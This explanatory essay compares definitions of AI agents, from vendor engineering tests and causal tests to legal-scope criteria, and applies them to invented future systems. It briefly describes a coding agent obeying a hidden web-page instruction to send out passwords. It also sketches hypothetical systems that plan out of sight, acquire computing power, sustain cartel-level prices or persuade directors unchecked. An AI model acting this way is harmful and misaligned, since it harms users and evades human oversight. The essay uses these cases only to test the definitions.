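A company that wants to know when its chatbot has become an agent may find it easier to answer one question than to check a list of features. Engineers usually ask whether the model chooses its own next step. Some theorists ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and others ask whether its goals and abilities come from inside it.

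### Control of the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives several examples of workflows, in which prewritten code, rather than the model, directs the process. In one example, a model writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and a model then writes the document. A programmer could draw this whole process as a flowchart before running it, but nobody could do the same for a coding agent's work on a failing test.

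Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems", so a system can be agentic without being an agent. The OECD does almost the opposite and reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents.

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, defines an agent as a system in which a language model decides the application's control flow, meaning the order in which its steps run. Its 2024 post *What is an agent?* acknowledges that this definition covers a very simple program in which a model sends each input down one of two paths. Few people would call that an agent, so the post recommends describing systems as more or less agentic. *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) keeps LangChain's definition and assigns systems levels based on who decides what each step produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available at all. A system's level rises as the model makes more of these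 decisions.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Nothing | Thermostat |
| Single model call | One output | Chatbot without tools |
| Chain | Several outputs, in a fixed order | Outline, then document |
| Router | Also which path to take | Program that sorts customers' messages |
| State machine | Also whether to continue or stop | Coding agent with a fixed set of tools |
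| Autonomous agent | Also which steps are available | Voyager, which learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them |

Only the Voyager example comes from Ou, but the others are easy to assign to a level. A coding agent could also reach the top level if it wrote a script, saved it and reused it in later tasks.

Ou describes Anthropic's definition as complementary, but the two disagree about routers. Ou counts a system as an agent once the model chooses the next step, which the model in a router does. Anthropic lists routing as a workflow, presumably because the model makes one choice and code does the rest. Anthropic also counts as a workflow a design in which a central model splits up a task, gives the parts to other models and combines their results, even though the central model decides what the parts are. One of its examples is a coding product that changes many files at once. A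 test based on whether the model chooses therefore also has to specify how many of the choices the model must make.

### Why engineers find the test easy

An engineer can often apply the test by finding the code that ends the program's run. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a loop in which the model decides when the work is finished. If the run ends because the program has completed a prewritten sequence of steps, the program is a workflow. The engineer doesn't have to settle whether the system understands anything or has goals.

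An engineer who answers the question also learns something about how to build the product. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Ou adds that a model with more control needs better monitoring, permissions and testing.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained that speakers at an Anthropic conference had used the word "agents" dozens of times without defining it. Hannah Moran of Anthropic then described agents as "models using tools in a loop". By that September, Willison thought enough people might agree on a definition to make the word useful jargon. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives Willison's version, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", as a common short definition.

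Even that short definition contains a list: a model, tools, a loop and a goal. A system that lacks any of them fails, as it would under a rule that requires every listed feature. The definition is easier to apply than most lists because the model, the tools and the loop are visible in the code.

Customers and regulators usually can't read the code, so they have to judge a system by its behaviour. A workflow with enough branches can look very much like an agent. Even falsifying a tool's result may not distinguish the two, because a good programmer may have written a branch for that situation.

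### Current wording at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has different definitions for different readers. Its practical guide, written for product and engineering teams, excludes applications, such as simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, that don't use a language model to control how the work proceeds. Its course for developers, *Building agents*, requires an agent to have instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on the user's behalf. *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent as a system that can plan, decide and act independently to achieve a goal.

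These differences could affect whether a real product counts as an agent. Suppose the program from earlier, which puts every document through the same twenty model calls, also updates a customer database. It seems to meet the definition in the developers' course, which accepts a system that is connected to other systems and acts on the user's input. But it fails the practical guide's test, as it failed Anthropic's.

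Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?*, last updated in April 2026, uses several features rather than a single test. It describes agents as software that pursues goals for users, shows reasoning, planning and memory, and has some autonomy to make decisions, learn and adapt. It then lists six key features, including collaboration and self-refinement, but doesn't say how many a system needs. It also inconsistently calls assistants a type of agent and then contrasts the two in a table, where an assistant can recommend actions but the user decides, while an agent decides independently. By that distinction, a coding agent would be closer to an assistant in manual mode and closer to an agent in automatic mode.

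Microsoft's wording varies most. Its *AI Agents FAQ* defines an agent as a system that achieves a set goal by acting on what it perceives, and includes "simple, rule-based programs", so the thermostat qualifies. Elsewhere, Microsoft says its agents go beyond generating responses because they plan work and take action. Yet the first example in its documentation for Agent Framework, a developer toolkit, is a "HelloAgent" with no tools. It sends a model a question about the largest city in France and returns the answer, which makes it a chatbot under OpenAI's definitions.

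| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: agent | No | No | Yes |
| LangChain | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's practical guide | No | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud | No | Unclear | Yes, in automatic mode |
| Microsoft's FAQ | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | No | Yes | Yes |

### How vendors stretch the label

HelloAgent shows how easily "agent" can come to mean any call to a language model, although first programming examples are usually trivial and Microsoft suggests adding tools next.

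People in the industry have noticed the same thing in marketing. Ou writes that vendors use the word for chatbots. Goldberg, Cowan and colleagues, in *Bessemer’s AI agent autonomy scale*, a venture capital firm's proposal for measuring agents, report that people call everything from chatbots to workflow software "agentic". A speaker in a conference talk published by IT Revolution claimed that most of today's "agents" are relabeled old workflow software, which marketers called copilots a year earlier and chatbots the year before that.

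None of these sources counted products, so "most" is a guess. Some of the people complaining sell or invest in what they would consider real agents, but the ICO, which has no product to sell, has noticed the practice too. Sales may not be the only motive for it, since Timaite and Castelle worry about companies shifting blame onto their products.

Buyers can check such claims against a single test, but LangChain's version has a loophole. A company could add a model that sorts questions into "billing" and "other", leave the rest of its chatbot unchanged, and truthfully say that a language model now decides the control flow.

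### Why the language model is hard to remove from the test

Most of these developers' definitions mention a language model, which ties them to one way of building agents. A self-driving car without a language model fails LangChain's test, however many decisions it makes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the loop to separate language-model agents from workflows, but notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too. Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?* mentions agent-based models, an older kind of simulation whose agents were not intelligent.

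The obvious fix is to ask whether the system, rather than the language model, chooses the next step, but then someone has to explain what counts as choosing. This is fairly clear in a coding agent, where a programmer wrote some steps and the model picked others. It is less clear in a traditional chess engine, where a programmer also wrote the code that picks the move, or in a thermostat, which picks between on and off in much the same way. Naming the language model lets engineers avoid this problem, which is reasonable when every system they build contains one.

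### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy "if its actions influenced the world in a different way". The definition starts from Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

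Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right. It ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it goes left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants the cheese should go right.

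That choice alone doesn't show that the mouse is an agent, since it might always go right. The experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse switches to going left, its choice depended on what the choice would achieve.

The experimenter could also leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slips to the opposite square 75% of the time. Going left would then be best even though the cheese is usually on the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of heading for the cheese would fail this test.

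The change has to be large enough to make a different action better. If the chance of cheese on the right fell only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right would succeed 55% of the time and going left 45%, so a perfectly rational mouse would still go right.

To make the idea formal, Kenton and colleagues divide the causal model into two layers. The first contains what happens in a single trial: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. The second contains the mechanisms that determine how each of these works, which are respectively the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the cheese's usual location. If changing the slipperiness of the ice changes the decision rule, the model includes an arrow from the slipperiness to the rule. One algorithm uses experiments to find these arrows, and another uses the arrows to identify which variables are decisions and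 which are the objectives those decisions serve.

Kenton and colleagues point out that if an agent is anything whose behaviour is easy to describe in terms of an objective, a rock that happens to be the right size might qualify. The causal test excludes the rock, so it handles this case better than a definition based only on actual behaviour can. It does so without mentioning language models, tools or loops.

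### Whether the designer is part of the agent

Considered without its designers, the thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

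They consider this an important insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It is less helpful in a legal definition. If the test includes how a system's designers would have responded, a door handle probably passes too, since its designers would have shaped it differently if doors worked differently.

A coding agent's weights also stay fixed after release, but the agent can change its behavior based on what it reads. Suppose a team changes its test command to also publish the program to customers, and explains this in the project's instructions. A competent coding agent would no longer run the command after every small edit. Similarly, the chatbot without tools can write shorter replies if the prompt explains that the user's screen cuts them off after fifty words.

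Whether either system has adapted its policy depends on how the policy is described. One reviewer might say that the new information changed the system's decision rule. Another might say that the rule was always to respond sensibly to the prompt, and only the prompt changed. On the second description, the coding agent is like a thermostat with a switch for heating and cooling, which changes the thermostat's behaviour but not its design.

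MacDermott and colleagues explain that this problem arises because *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and researchers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes them. MacDermott helped write both papers, so the correction comes from within the same research programme. The later measure of goal-directedness avoids the problem by using ordinary causal models.

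### Functional agency and the return of the list

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by Erik Miehling and others at IBM Research, adopts the causal definition and divides it into three conditions. A system has functional agency if it can:

- generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment (action generation)
- represent how actions relate to outcomes (outcome model)
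- change its behaviour when that relationship changes, so that it keeps or improves its performance (adaptation).

Each condition has three levels. Actions can be based only on the latest observation (reactive), on a summary of what has happened so far (stateful) or, at the highest level, on flexible knowledge and beliefs (epistemic). An outcome model can capture associations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Adaptation can be contextual, parametric or reflective, as described above.

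| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Self-driving car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

These ratings are from Miehling and colleagues, who don't rate a coding agent. A coding agent is probably stateful and contextual, like the language model inside it, but its outcome model could be more advanced because it can edit a file, run the tests and see what the edit did.

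The result is a short feature list. A system must meet all three conditions to have functional agency, and a graded definition describes how much it has. The thermostat fails two of the conditions. The language model meets all three at a low level, so a chatbot without tools has some functional agency. Miehling and colleagues then write that "practically" an agent is a language model, or a similar model that also handles other media such as images, with access to tools. That excludes the chatbot, and also seems to exclude the self-driving car and the gripper, which are both in their own table.

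Splitting the causal test into parts also makes it stricter. A simple learner could try actions at random and repeat whichever ones earned a reward. It would eventually change its behaviour if the effects of its actions changed, so it would satisfy the idea behind *Discovering Agents*. But it might never represent how its actions led to outcomes, and so lack functional agency. Requiring that representation makes sense for someone interested in reasoning, but perhaps not for someone worried about accidents, because a system that finds a harmful strategy by trial and error can do as much damage as one that finds it by prediction.

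### Testing a deployed product

An outside reviewer could run a small version of the causal test on a coding agent. The reviewer sets up a practice project with two commands, one that runs the tests and one that only clears old results, and explains both in the instructions. After twenty runs, the reviewer swaps what the commands do, updates the instructions and does twenty more. In another twenty runs, the reviewer changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the test report, to check that the agent isn't just reacting to any change in its instructions. If the agent picks the right command nearly every time in all three sets, it has responded to what its actions do.

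A single yes-or-no result could hide partial adaptation. In the maze experiment, for example, the model usually but not always ignored a key that had become useless.

A failed test would be hard to interpret, because the agent might not care what the command does or might have overlooked the updated instructions. *Discovering Agents* allows for the second possibility by requiring that the system be aware of the change, but a reviewer can't easily check awareness in a commercial product. Giving the agent several chances to see the new results would provide better evidence, though some doubt would remain.

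The full method is much more demanding, because it requires changing and measuring every mechanism in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues consider automatic discovery most promising where experiments take few resources, as in software simulations, while MacDermott and colleagues call the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. If the definition includes the creation process, a reviewer would even have to ask the developer to retrain the model in an altered environment.

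Functional agency is also hard to test for, because a reviewer has to show that the system has an outcome model. The reviewer could ask a coding agent to predict what a command will do before running it. That wouldn't work for a robotic gripper, which may model the effects of its grip accurately but can't describe them.

### Agency from within

Functional agency concerns only how a system pursues a goal it is given. Miehling and colleagues distinguish it from the stronger condition of generating one's own goals, which some writers consider essential to agency.

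Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, give the most developed version of this argument about current AI. They draw on Descartes, who grounded agency in independent thought, and on autonomous beings in science fiction. They call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from engineered workflows around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise within it. They compare systems on five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In their view, genuine agency requires the structures for all five to be inside the system.

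By that standard, today's products lack goals and an identity of their own. A coding agent gets its task from a user and its role from the scaffold's instructions. Permission settings and a stopping rule regulate it from outside. It also falls short on learning. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), the paper describes learning as continuous and internal, with the agent updating its parameters from experience in use and from situations it simulates for itself. Saving notes in a file would not be enough. The thermostat and the chatbot are even further from being agentive.

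Xing and colleagues also propose a design for an agentive system, the Goal-Identity-Configurator. It would break large goals into smaller ones, develop its identity over time, and test possible actions in a separately trained model of the world. A learned component would regulate its behaviour. A summary posted with *Critique of Agent Model* says that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

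There is a good case for asking where a system's competence comes from. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the same language model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on the software around it, including how that software stores memory and handles failed steps. If changing the retry rule makes a system far more persistent, describing persistence as part of the model's character is misleading. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language model agents have an "identity crisis" that comes from the models inside them, and calls for scientific tests of whether they meet the criteria for agency.

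*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes agentic AI as delegated human agency, and warns that talk of an agent "escaping control" can hide the people who are accountable. That warning is useful after an accident, but it doesn't show that the system was harmless or that no one needed a term for it beforehand.

### Problems with the boundary between inside and outside

Whether an ability comes from within a system depends on what counts as part of the system. The scaffold is outside the model but part of the product a customer buys. If the system is the whole product, its saved notes and stopping rule are internal, so it counts as more agentive even though its engineering hasn't changed. Xing and colleagues evidently have a narrower boundary in mind, but they need to defend it, since people also rely on notebooks and calendars to keep track of their goals.

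It is also doubtful that a modern coding agent's competence comes mainly from an engineered workflow. Anthropic describes the usual implementation as a simple loop with tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that the software around the model is necessary but not enough to make a competent agent. Competence depends on both, so a test that attributes it to one or the other will often give an unclear answer.

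This approach still relies on a list. It asks the same question about five dimensions, and a system must pass on all five. A system that learned continuously and set its own goals but relied on outside software for self-regulation would not count as having genuine agency, although many people would find it more worrying than any current product.

Even the philosophical sources can support different verdicts on the same system. Miehling and colleagues and Wissuchek and Zschech both refer to a 2009 account of minimal agency that includes "normativity". Wissuchek and Zschech explain normativity as behaviour guided by specific goals, while Miehling and colleagues use it to illustrate generating one's own goals. A coding agent's behaviour is guided by specific goals, but the agent mostly doesn't generate them itself.

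*Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) sets a higher standard and calls much of agentic AI a "sophisticated facade". It reserves the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably include only living organisms. That may be right about life, but the category can't be used to distinguish between AI products because it contains none of them.

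### Managing risk, whatever the source of the goal

A definition used to manage risk has to cover systems that act, even if their goals come from somebody else. Suppose a coding agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a stranger, and follows it. The goal came from an attacker, but the theft is as serious as if the agent had thought of it. Some of the same precautions would prevent both, such as restricting which sites the agent can contact. A safety rule limited to agentive systems would wrongly exclude this agent.

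*Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. According to a summary in The Living Library, the profiles are meant to guide developers, policymakers and the public, and cover systems ranging from task-specific assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose systems. None of the four properties depends on where a goal came from, so a coding agent that works on its user's goals can have a detailed profile, even though Xing and colleagues would not consider it agentive.

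Xing and colleagues could accept most of this, because they are also asking what developers should build next and which fears about AI are justified. They want agentive systems to remain under human oversight, and their distinction might help regulators decide how strict that oversight should be. An inspector can read the permission settings in a scaffold, but would find it much harder to check limits that a system had learned and stored in its weights. Regulators could reasonably impose extra duties on systems with learned limits while still applying the basic duties to any system that acts.

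## Which future systems the definitions would miss

One way to test how long a definition will last is to apply it to systems that nobody has built yet. The four systems below are invented, although parts of each already exist. Whether leaving one out is a mistake depends on the definition's purpose. This section assumes the definition is for a safety rule meant to cover any AI system that could do serious harm while pursuing a goal without anyone checking what it is doing.

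### Four hypothetical systems

The silent planner is a single model that plans a whole job inside its network without writing out any reasoning. When asked to move a company's records to a new database, it outputs one long program, which runs once. It also keeps an internal representation of the company's computers that only it can read, and updates it after each job.

The maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues suggest that some hidden planning already happens, but only over a few moves. That is weak evidence that a system could plan a task as long as a database migration this way. Developers have also mostly moved away from hidden planning. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that inference is moving from immediate answers towards "deliberative reasoning", with chains of thought and several agents criticising one another's work.

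The self-directed learner runs on rented servers and retrains its own network every night on the results of the day's work. It forms its own goals and has recently been acquiring more computing power. Nobody gives it instructions, and its work has no set end.

The ideal agentic system that Wissuchek and Zschech describe is probably the furthest from existing products. It learns from new data and goes as far as "rewriting its code-base or evolving new model architectures", but an ideal type is a standard for comparing real products. Sellers sometimes imply that their products are close to this ideal. The Bank of Singapore said that its system, which writes reports on clients' wealth, had "intelligent initiative", yet Osmond and Jego point out that it does nothing until an employee uploads documents.

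The pricing swarm consists of thousands of simple programs, one per shop. Each matches its rivals' prices, occasionally tries a small increase, and keeps it if the shop's profit goes up. Because the other programs match these increases, prices settle near the level a cartel would choose and return to it after a disturbance, even though no program contains a representation of that outcome.

The Flash Crash of 2010 showed that simple trading programs can together produce a large effect, though the crash was not a goal they pursued. A more recent example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans are "welcome to observe". According to PPC Land, the OECD's paper treats it as an early sign of "emerging collective dynamics". Its agents are far more capable than the pricing programs, so Moltbook shows that agents can interact on a large scale, but not that simple agents can sustain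 a joint outcome.

The persuader is a chatbot with a long memory and one lasting goal, which is to get a company's directors to approve a merger. It talks to the directors and their staff every day and adapts its arguments to each of them. It cannot send an email or edit a file, so people carry out every step.

Very little of this needs new technology. Gervais and Nay write in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that AI systems already "negotiate, advise, adapt to obstacles, and shape human decision-making". Chatbots can already remember earlier conversations, and a developer could write the lasting goal into the instructions.

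### Six definitions applied to the four systems

The table uses only the agency criteria of the 2025 AI Agent Index, because the self-directed learner would also fail the index's requirement that the public can use a system. The "4 of 6" rule counts the properties in Liu and colleagues' risk framework: goal, perception, action, iteration, adaptation and termination. The developer's structural test is Anthropic's definition of an agent. The causal test comes from Kenton and colleagues, as adopted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. The minimum requirements come from Brinnae Bent's paper, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*.

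| Definition | Silent planner | Self-directed learner | Pricing swarm | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Index, agency criteria | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| "4 of 6" properties | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a group | Yes |
| Bent's minimum requirements | Probably | Yes | No | Probably |
| OECD: agentic AI | No | No, if it is one agent | Doubtful | No |
| Anthropic: agent | Doubtful | Only with a language model | No | Doubtful |
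| Causal test | Probably | Yes | Depends on the causal model | Yes |

The minimum-count rule does best, but its results depend heavily on the minimum chosen. If all six properties are required, none of the four systems qualifies. The silent planner does not work in repeated cycles, the learner never stops, the swarm has neither a defined goal nor a stopping point, and the persuader does not act directly. If only five are required, every system except the swarm qualifies, and if only four are required, the swarm does too.

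That result depends partly on the choice of examples, since three of the four lack only one property. A stranger system might lack three. The "4 of 6" rule is also very permissive. The thermostat passes, and so does a chatbot without tools, whether or not it has a goal, because it reads messages, takes repeated turns, changes its answer when the user objects and stops when the reply is finished.

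### Verdicts that turn on interpretation

The silent planner makes only one tool call, so it falls short of the Index's threshold of three, but it would meet the underlying criterion of long-term planning.

Bent requires planning in several steps but does not require the steps to be visible, and recommends evaluating what a system can do instead of relying on its architecture. That favours including the silent planner, if a reviewer can find a way to test it. The result under Anthropic's test is less certain. An engineer who read the code would find a single call to a model followed by a program that runs in a fixed order, which looks like a workflow, but the model set that order itself.

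A reviewer could run the causal test on the planner by changing what one database command does. As with a coding agent, critics could still object that only the prompt had changed.

The self-directed learner might not meet two of the Index's criteria because nobody gives it tasks or instructions. The threshold for goal complexity includes accepting a high-level task, and the generality criterion concerns vague instructions. A reviewer might reasonably treat both as abilities and pass the learner if it could follow an instruction when given one. Bent's definition avoids the problem by allowing objectives to be "externally specified or internally generated".

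Under the OECD's vocabulary, the learner has agency, because it forms its own goals, but it isn't agentic AI, because it works alone. Oddly, it could become agentic AI by copying itself and sharing the work with the copy.

A system that never stops training passes the causal test more clearly than any product on sale. The distinction that Kenton and colleagues drew between the training process and the finished policy does not apply to it, because it has no finished policy.

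The main difficulty with the pricing swarm is deciding what counts as the system. Foster describes the new combination of properties as occurring "in a single general-purpose system", and most other definitions also assume a single identifiable system. The OECD's notion is more promising because it covers groups. But its term "co-ordinated" may imply that someone arranged the co-ordination, and the pricing programs may be too simple to count as AI agents.

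A causal test of whether the swarm acts as a single agent would need an experiment on the whole market. If a new tax made high prices less profitable for the shops as a group, and prices then fell, a researcher who treated the average price as the group's decision might conclude that the group had adapted. Another researcher could fit the same data with a model of thousands of programs, each responding to its own shop's profit, and might see no need to include a group agent.

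The persuader's status as an agent depends on whether people are part of its environment. Bent allows that a recommendation system may have a real effect on its environment through its users' behaviour. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that changes how directors vote has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.

Staufer and colleagues deliberately exclude systems like the persuader, since their criterion contrasts changing the environment with "merely conversing with users". They explain that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they write, whereas agents can cause it directly. That distinction is sensible for an index of products that do things on computers. For the safety rule it would be a wrongful exclusion, because the persuader gets things done through the people it persuades, and they are not checking its work.

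### Causes of wrongful exclusion

Some definitions exclude new systems because they require a specific technology. Anthropic's definition of an agent requires a large language model and the ICO's account of agentic AI requires a foundation model, so a learner built on another kind of network would meet neither. Foster's working definition is safer because it does not require a foundation model, although Foster uses such models to explain why the four properties now occur together.

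A definition can also depend on parts that are visible only in current designs. *Emergence of Agentic AI* describes a group of agents "governed by a central orchestrator". The swarm has no orchestrator, but neither does a coding agent that works alone, so this wording is already too narrow. Similarly, Osmond and Jego want regulators to recognise the loop in which software runs a model's tool calls. An inspector could find that loop in almost any agent sold in 2026, but not in the silent planner.

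Numerical thresholds cause a third kind of error, because they can exclude a system that does a great deal in one tool call. The word "reliably" in the Index's threshold could also exclude systems that are dangerous because they are unreliable. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, repeats an example from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, in which a definition that requires a machine to achieve its goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Regulators should care about such a car. Similarly, an agent that gets a third of its tool calls wrong might fail the Index's threshold and be more dangerous because of those errors.

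The assumption that a human gives the instructions is probably the hardest to notice, because it is true of nearly every product. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as accomplishing goals "on behalf of users" and analyses them with the help of agency law, which covers relationships where an agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control. This works well for an assistant that spends its user's money, since the law has long dealt with agents who know more than their principals or exceed their authority. It works less well for the self-directed learner, which has no principal.

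Kolt quotes a related warning from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of an article about deployments with no identifiable developer or deployer. The article finds that all five liability doctrines it tests, including negligence and strict liability, fail in such cases because there is nobody to hold responsible. If the definition of an agent also required a user, such a system would fall outside the safety rule as well as the liability rules.

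### Features that stop separating anything

The opposite failure happens when a feature becomes so common that checking for it reveals little. Tool use is approaching that point. PPC Land reports a 920% increase in code repositories that used agent frameworks between early 2023 and mid-2025, and Staufer and colleagues mention a website that lists more than 600 "agentic" systems. By the end of 2025, ordinary chatbots met all the Index's agency criteria.

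Under an all-required rule, a universal feature does no direct harm, because the other features can still exclude systems. Under a minimum-count rule, it counts toward every system's total. With the invented figures used earlier, a "4 of 6" rule lets in 7% of the systems that don't belong. If two of the six features become universal, it lets in 35%, and if three do, 66%. People may not notice the change, because the wording of the rule stays the same.

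Conversely, people may stop calling coding agents agentic once they are common in offices, and keep the word for something newer. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's similar complaint about AI that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Such a shift would not change a definition written into a statute, as Schuett notes about AI, but the word could then have a meaning in the statute that most readers had forgotten.

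So far, the term "agent" has mostly broadened. Google's glossary lists the "state machine agent", whose workflows follow rigid rules, as a type of agent. Anthropic would call many such systems workflows. If the term covers both fixed workflows and self-directed systems, buyers can learn little from it about how a product works.

### Functional wording, lower counts and open lists

Functional wording describes what a feature achieves without specifying how. "Write access to a computer" could become "can change things outside itself, directly or through people", which would cover the persuader. Gervais and Nay provide some legal support for this approach. They argue that intent in law has never been simply a description of someone's mental state, and that courts routinely infer or attribute it to allocate blame and manage risk. A statute could treat an AI system's goals the same way.

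A drawback of functional wording is that it is very broad. A weather forecast, for example, changes things through people when someone reads it and takes an umbrella. Functional wording is also harder to check, which is largely why Osmond and Jego prefer mechanisms such as permissions and system prompts. They are right that an inspector can audit a permission much more easily than a goal. However, a law can use functional wording to decide which systems it covers and still require developers to document the systems' permissions.

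Meeting a threshold could also be sufficient evidence that a system is an agent without being necessary. A product that makes three dependent tool calls with no human approval might count as an agent unless its developer shows otherwise, while a system that makes no tool calls could qualify on other evidence. Today's products could be classified quickly, but new designs would take longer and cost more to classify because somebody would have to work out how to test them.

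Lowering the count is simpler and needs no new wording, but even a small reduction can admit systems that the definition should exclude. Of the four systems, moving from "5 of 6" to "4 of 6" adds the swarm but also the thermostat. Requiring a core feature could keep the thermostat out, but every worrying future system would have to share that feature. Action seems the obvious choice, but if read narrowly, it excludes the persuader.

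An open-ended clause adds something like "or any other system with comparable effects" to the list. Bent's framework is open-ended in a milder way, since researchers can add dimensions to it as the technology changes. This does little harm in a paper, but it can make a legal definition unacceptably vague. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", and the EU's Court of Justice requires laws to let people know exactly what their obligations are.

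A regulator could reduce the problem by publicly naming each new class of system and applying the clause to that class only from then on. Developers would know whether the clause applied to their systems, but it would still miss the first harmful system of each new kind.

### Expert discretion and scheduled revision

Experts can recognise a system that the drafters of a definition did not foresee. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, for example, allowed for discretion, so it could have included the silent planner.

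The second edition gives a little evidence of how consistently such reviewers work. Staufer and colleagues had at least one other person check every entry, and found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. The rate is probably low partly because the entries mostly recorded facts such as prices and documented safety features, and because a reviewer who can see a colleague's answer is more likely to agree with it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the harder judgement of whether a system is agentic.

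Leaving the decision to a committee's discretion also makes it hard for companies to plan, because a developer can count tool calls before release but can't predict what the committee will decide. Experts also overlook some systems, particularly if they have all spent their careers on language models.

Scheduled revision addresses this by planning for the definition to go out of date. The Index changed its criteria after a year, which made its two editions hard to compare. Legislatures are slower to revise their definitions. If a law came up for revision every three years and new kinds of system appeared at random times, the average delay between a system's appearance and the next scheduled revision would be a year and a half, plus drafting time.

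Under Liu and colleagues' framework, organisations should reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, rather than on fixed dates. This is a good way to catch a chatbot that has just gained write access. But if the list of features lacks the one that matters, a second assessment with the same list will miss it again.

### Schuett's requirements for legal definitions

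The most ambitious remedy is to define the risk instead of the kind of system. Jonas Schuett makes this argument about the term "AI". He focuses on material scope, the legal term for the part of a rule that determines what the rule applies to.

Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition, mainly from EU and US law:

- It must not be over-inclusive, because the principle of proportionality forbids a law to go further than its objective needs.
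- It must not be under-inclusive, because a law that misses its target is ineffective.
- It must be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it.
- People without expert knowledge must be able to understand it.
- It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have.
- It should be flexible, with no elements that technical progress is likely to overtake.

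Over-inclusion corresponds to wrongful inclusion, and under-inclusion to wrongful exclusion. Legal certainty in the EU and the vagueness doctrine in the United States support making definitions precise and understandable. Making them practicable and flexible is only good legislative practice.

Schuett argues against the term "AI" because no existing definition meets the most important of these requirements. The term covers systems that play games, predict protein structures and diagnose eye disease, whose risks have little in common. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself disputed, and others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no easier to define. He also doubts the textbook idea of a rational agent, since nobody has settled how often a system must choose the best action to count as rational.

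He proposes that lawmakers start with the risks they want to reduce and name their main causes. The causes can be technical approaches (how a system is made), applications (what people use it for) or capabilities (what it can do). He scores each option against the six requirements and acknowledges that the scores are subjective.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
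|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Much of this applies to "agentic AI". Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds people of their friends' birthdays with one that can buy things. Both might count as agents, but consumer protection law is mainly needed for the second.

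His alternative is less convincing as a way to catch future systems. By his own scoring, every option is under-inclusive. He suggests combining elements, such as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". This reduces over-inclusion, as he intends, but the rule covers only systems that have all three elements, so the police could escape it by buying a system trained in some other way.

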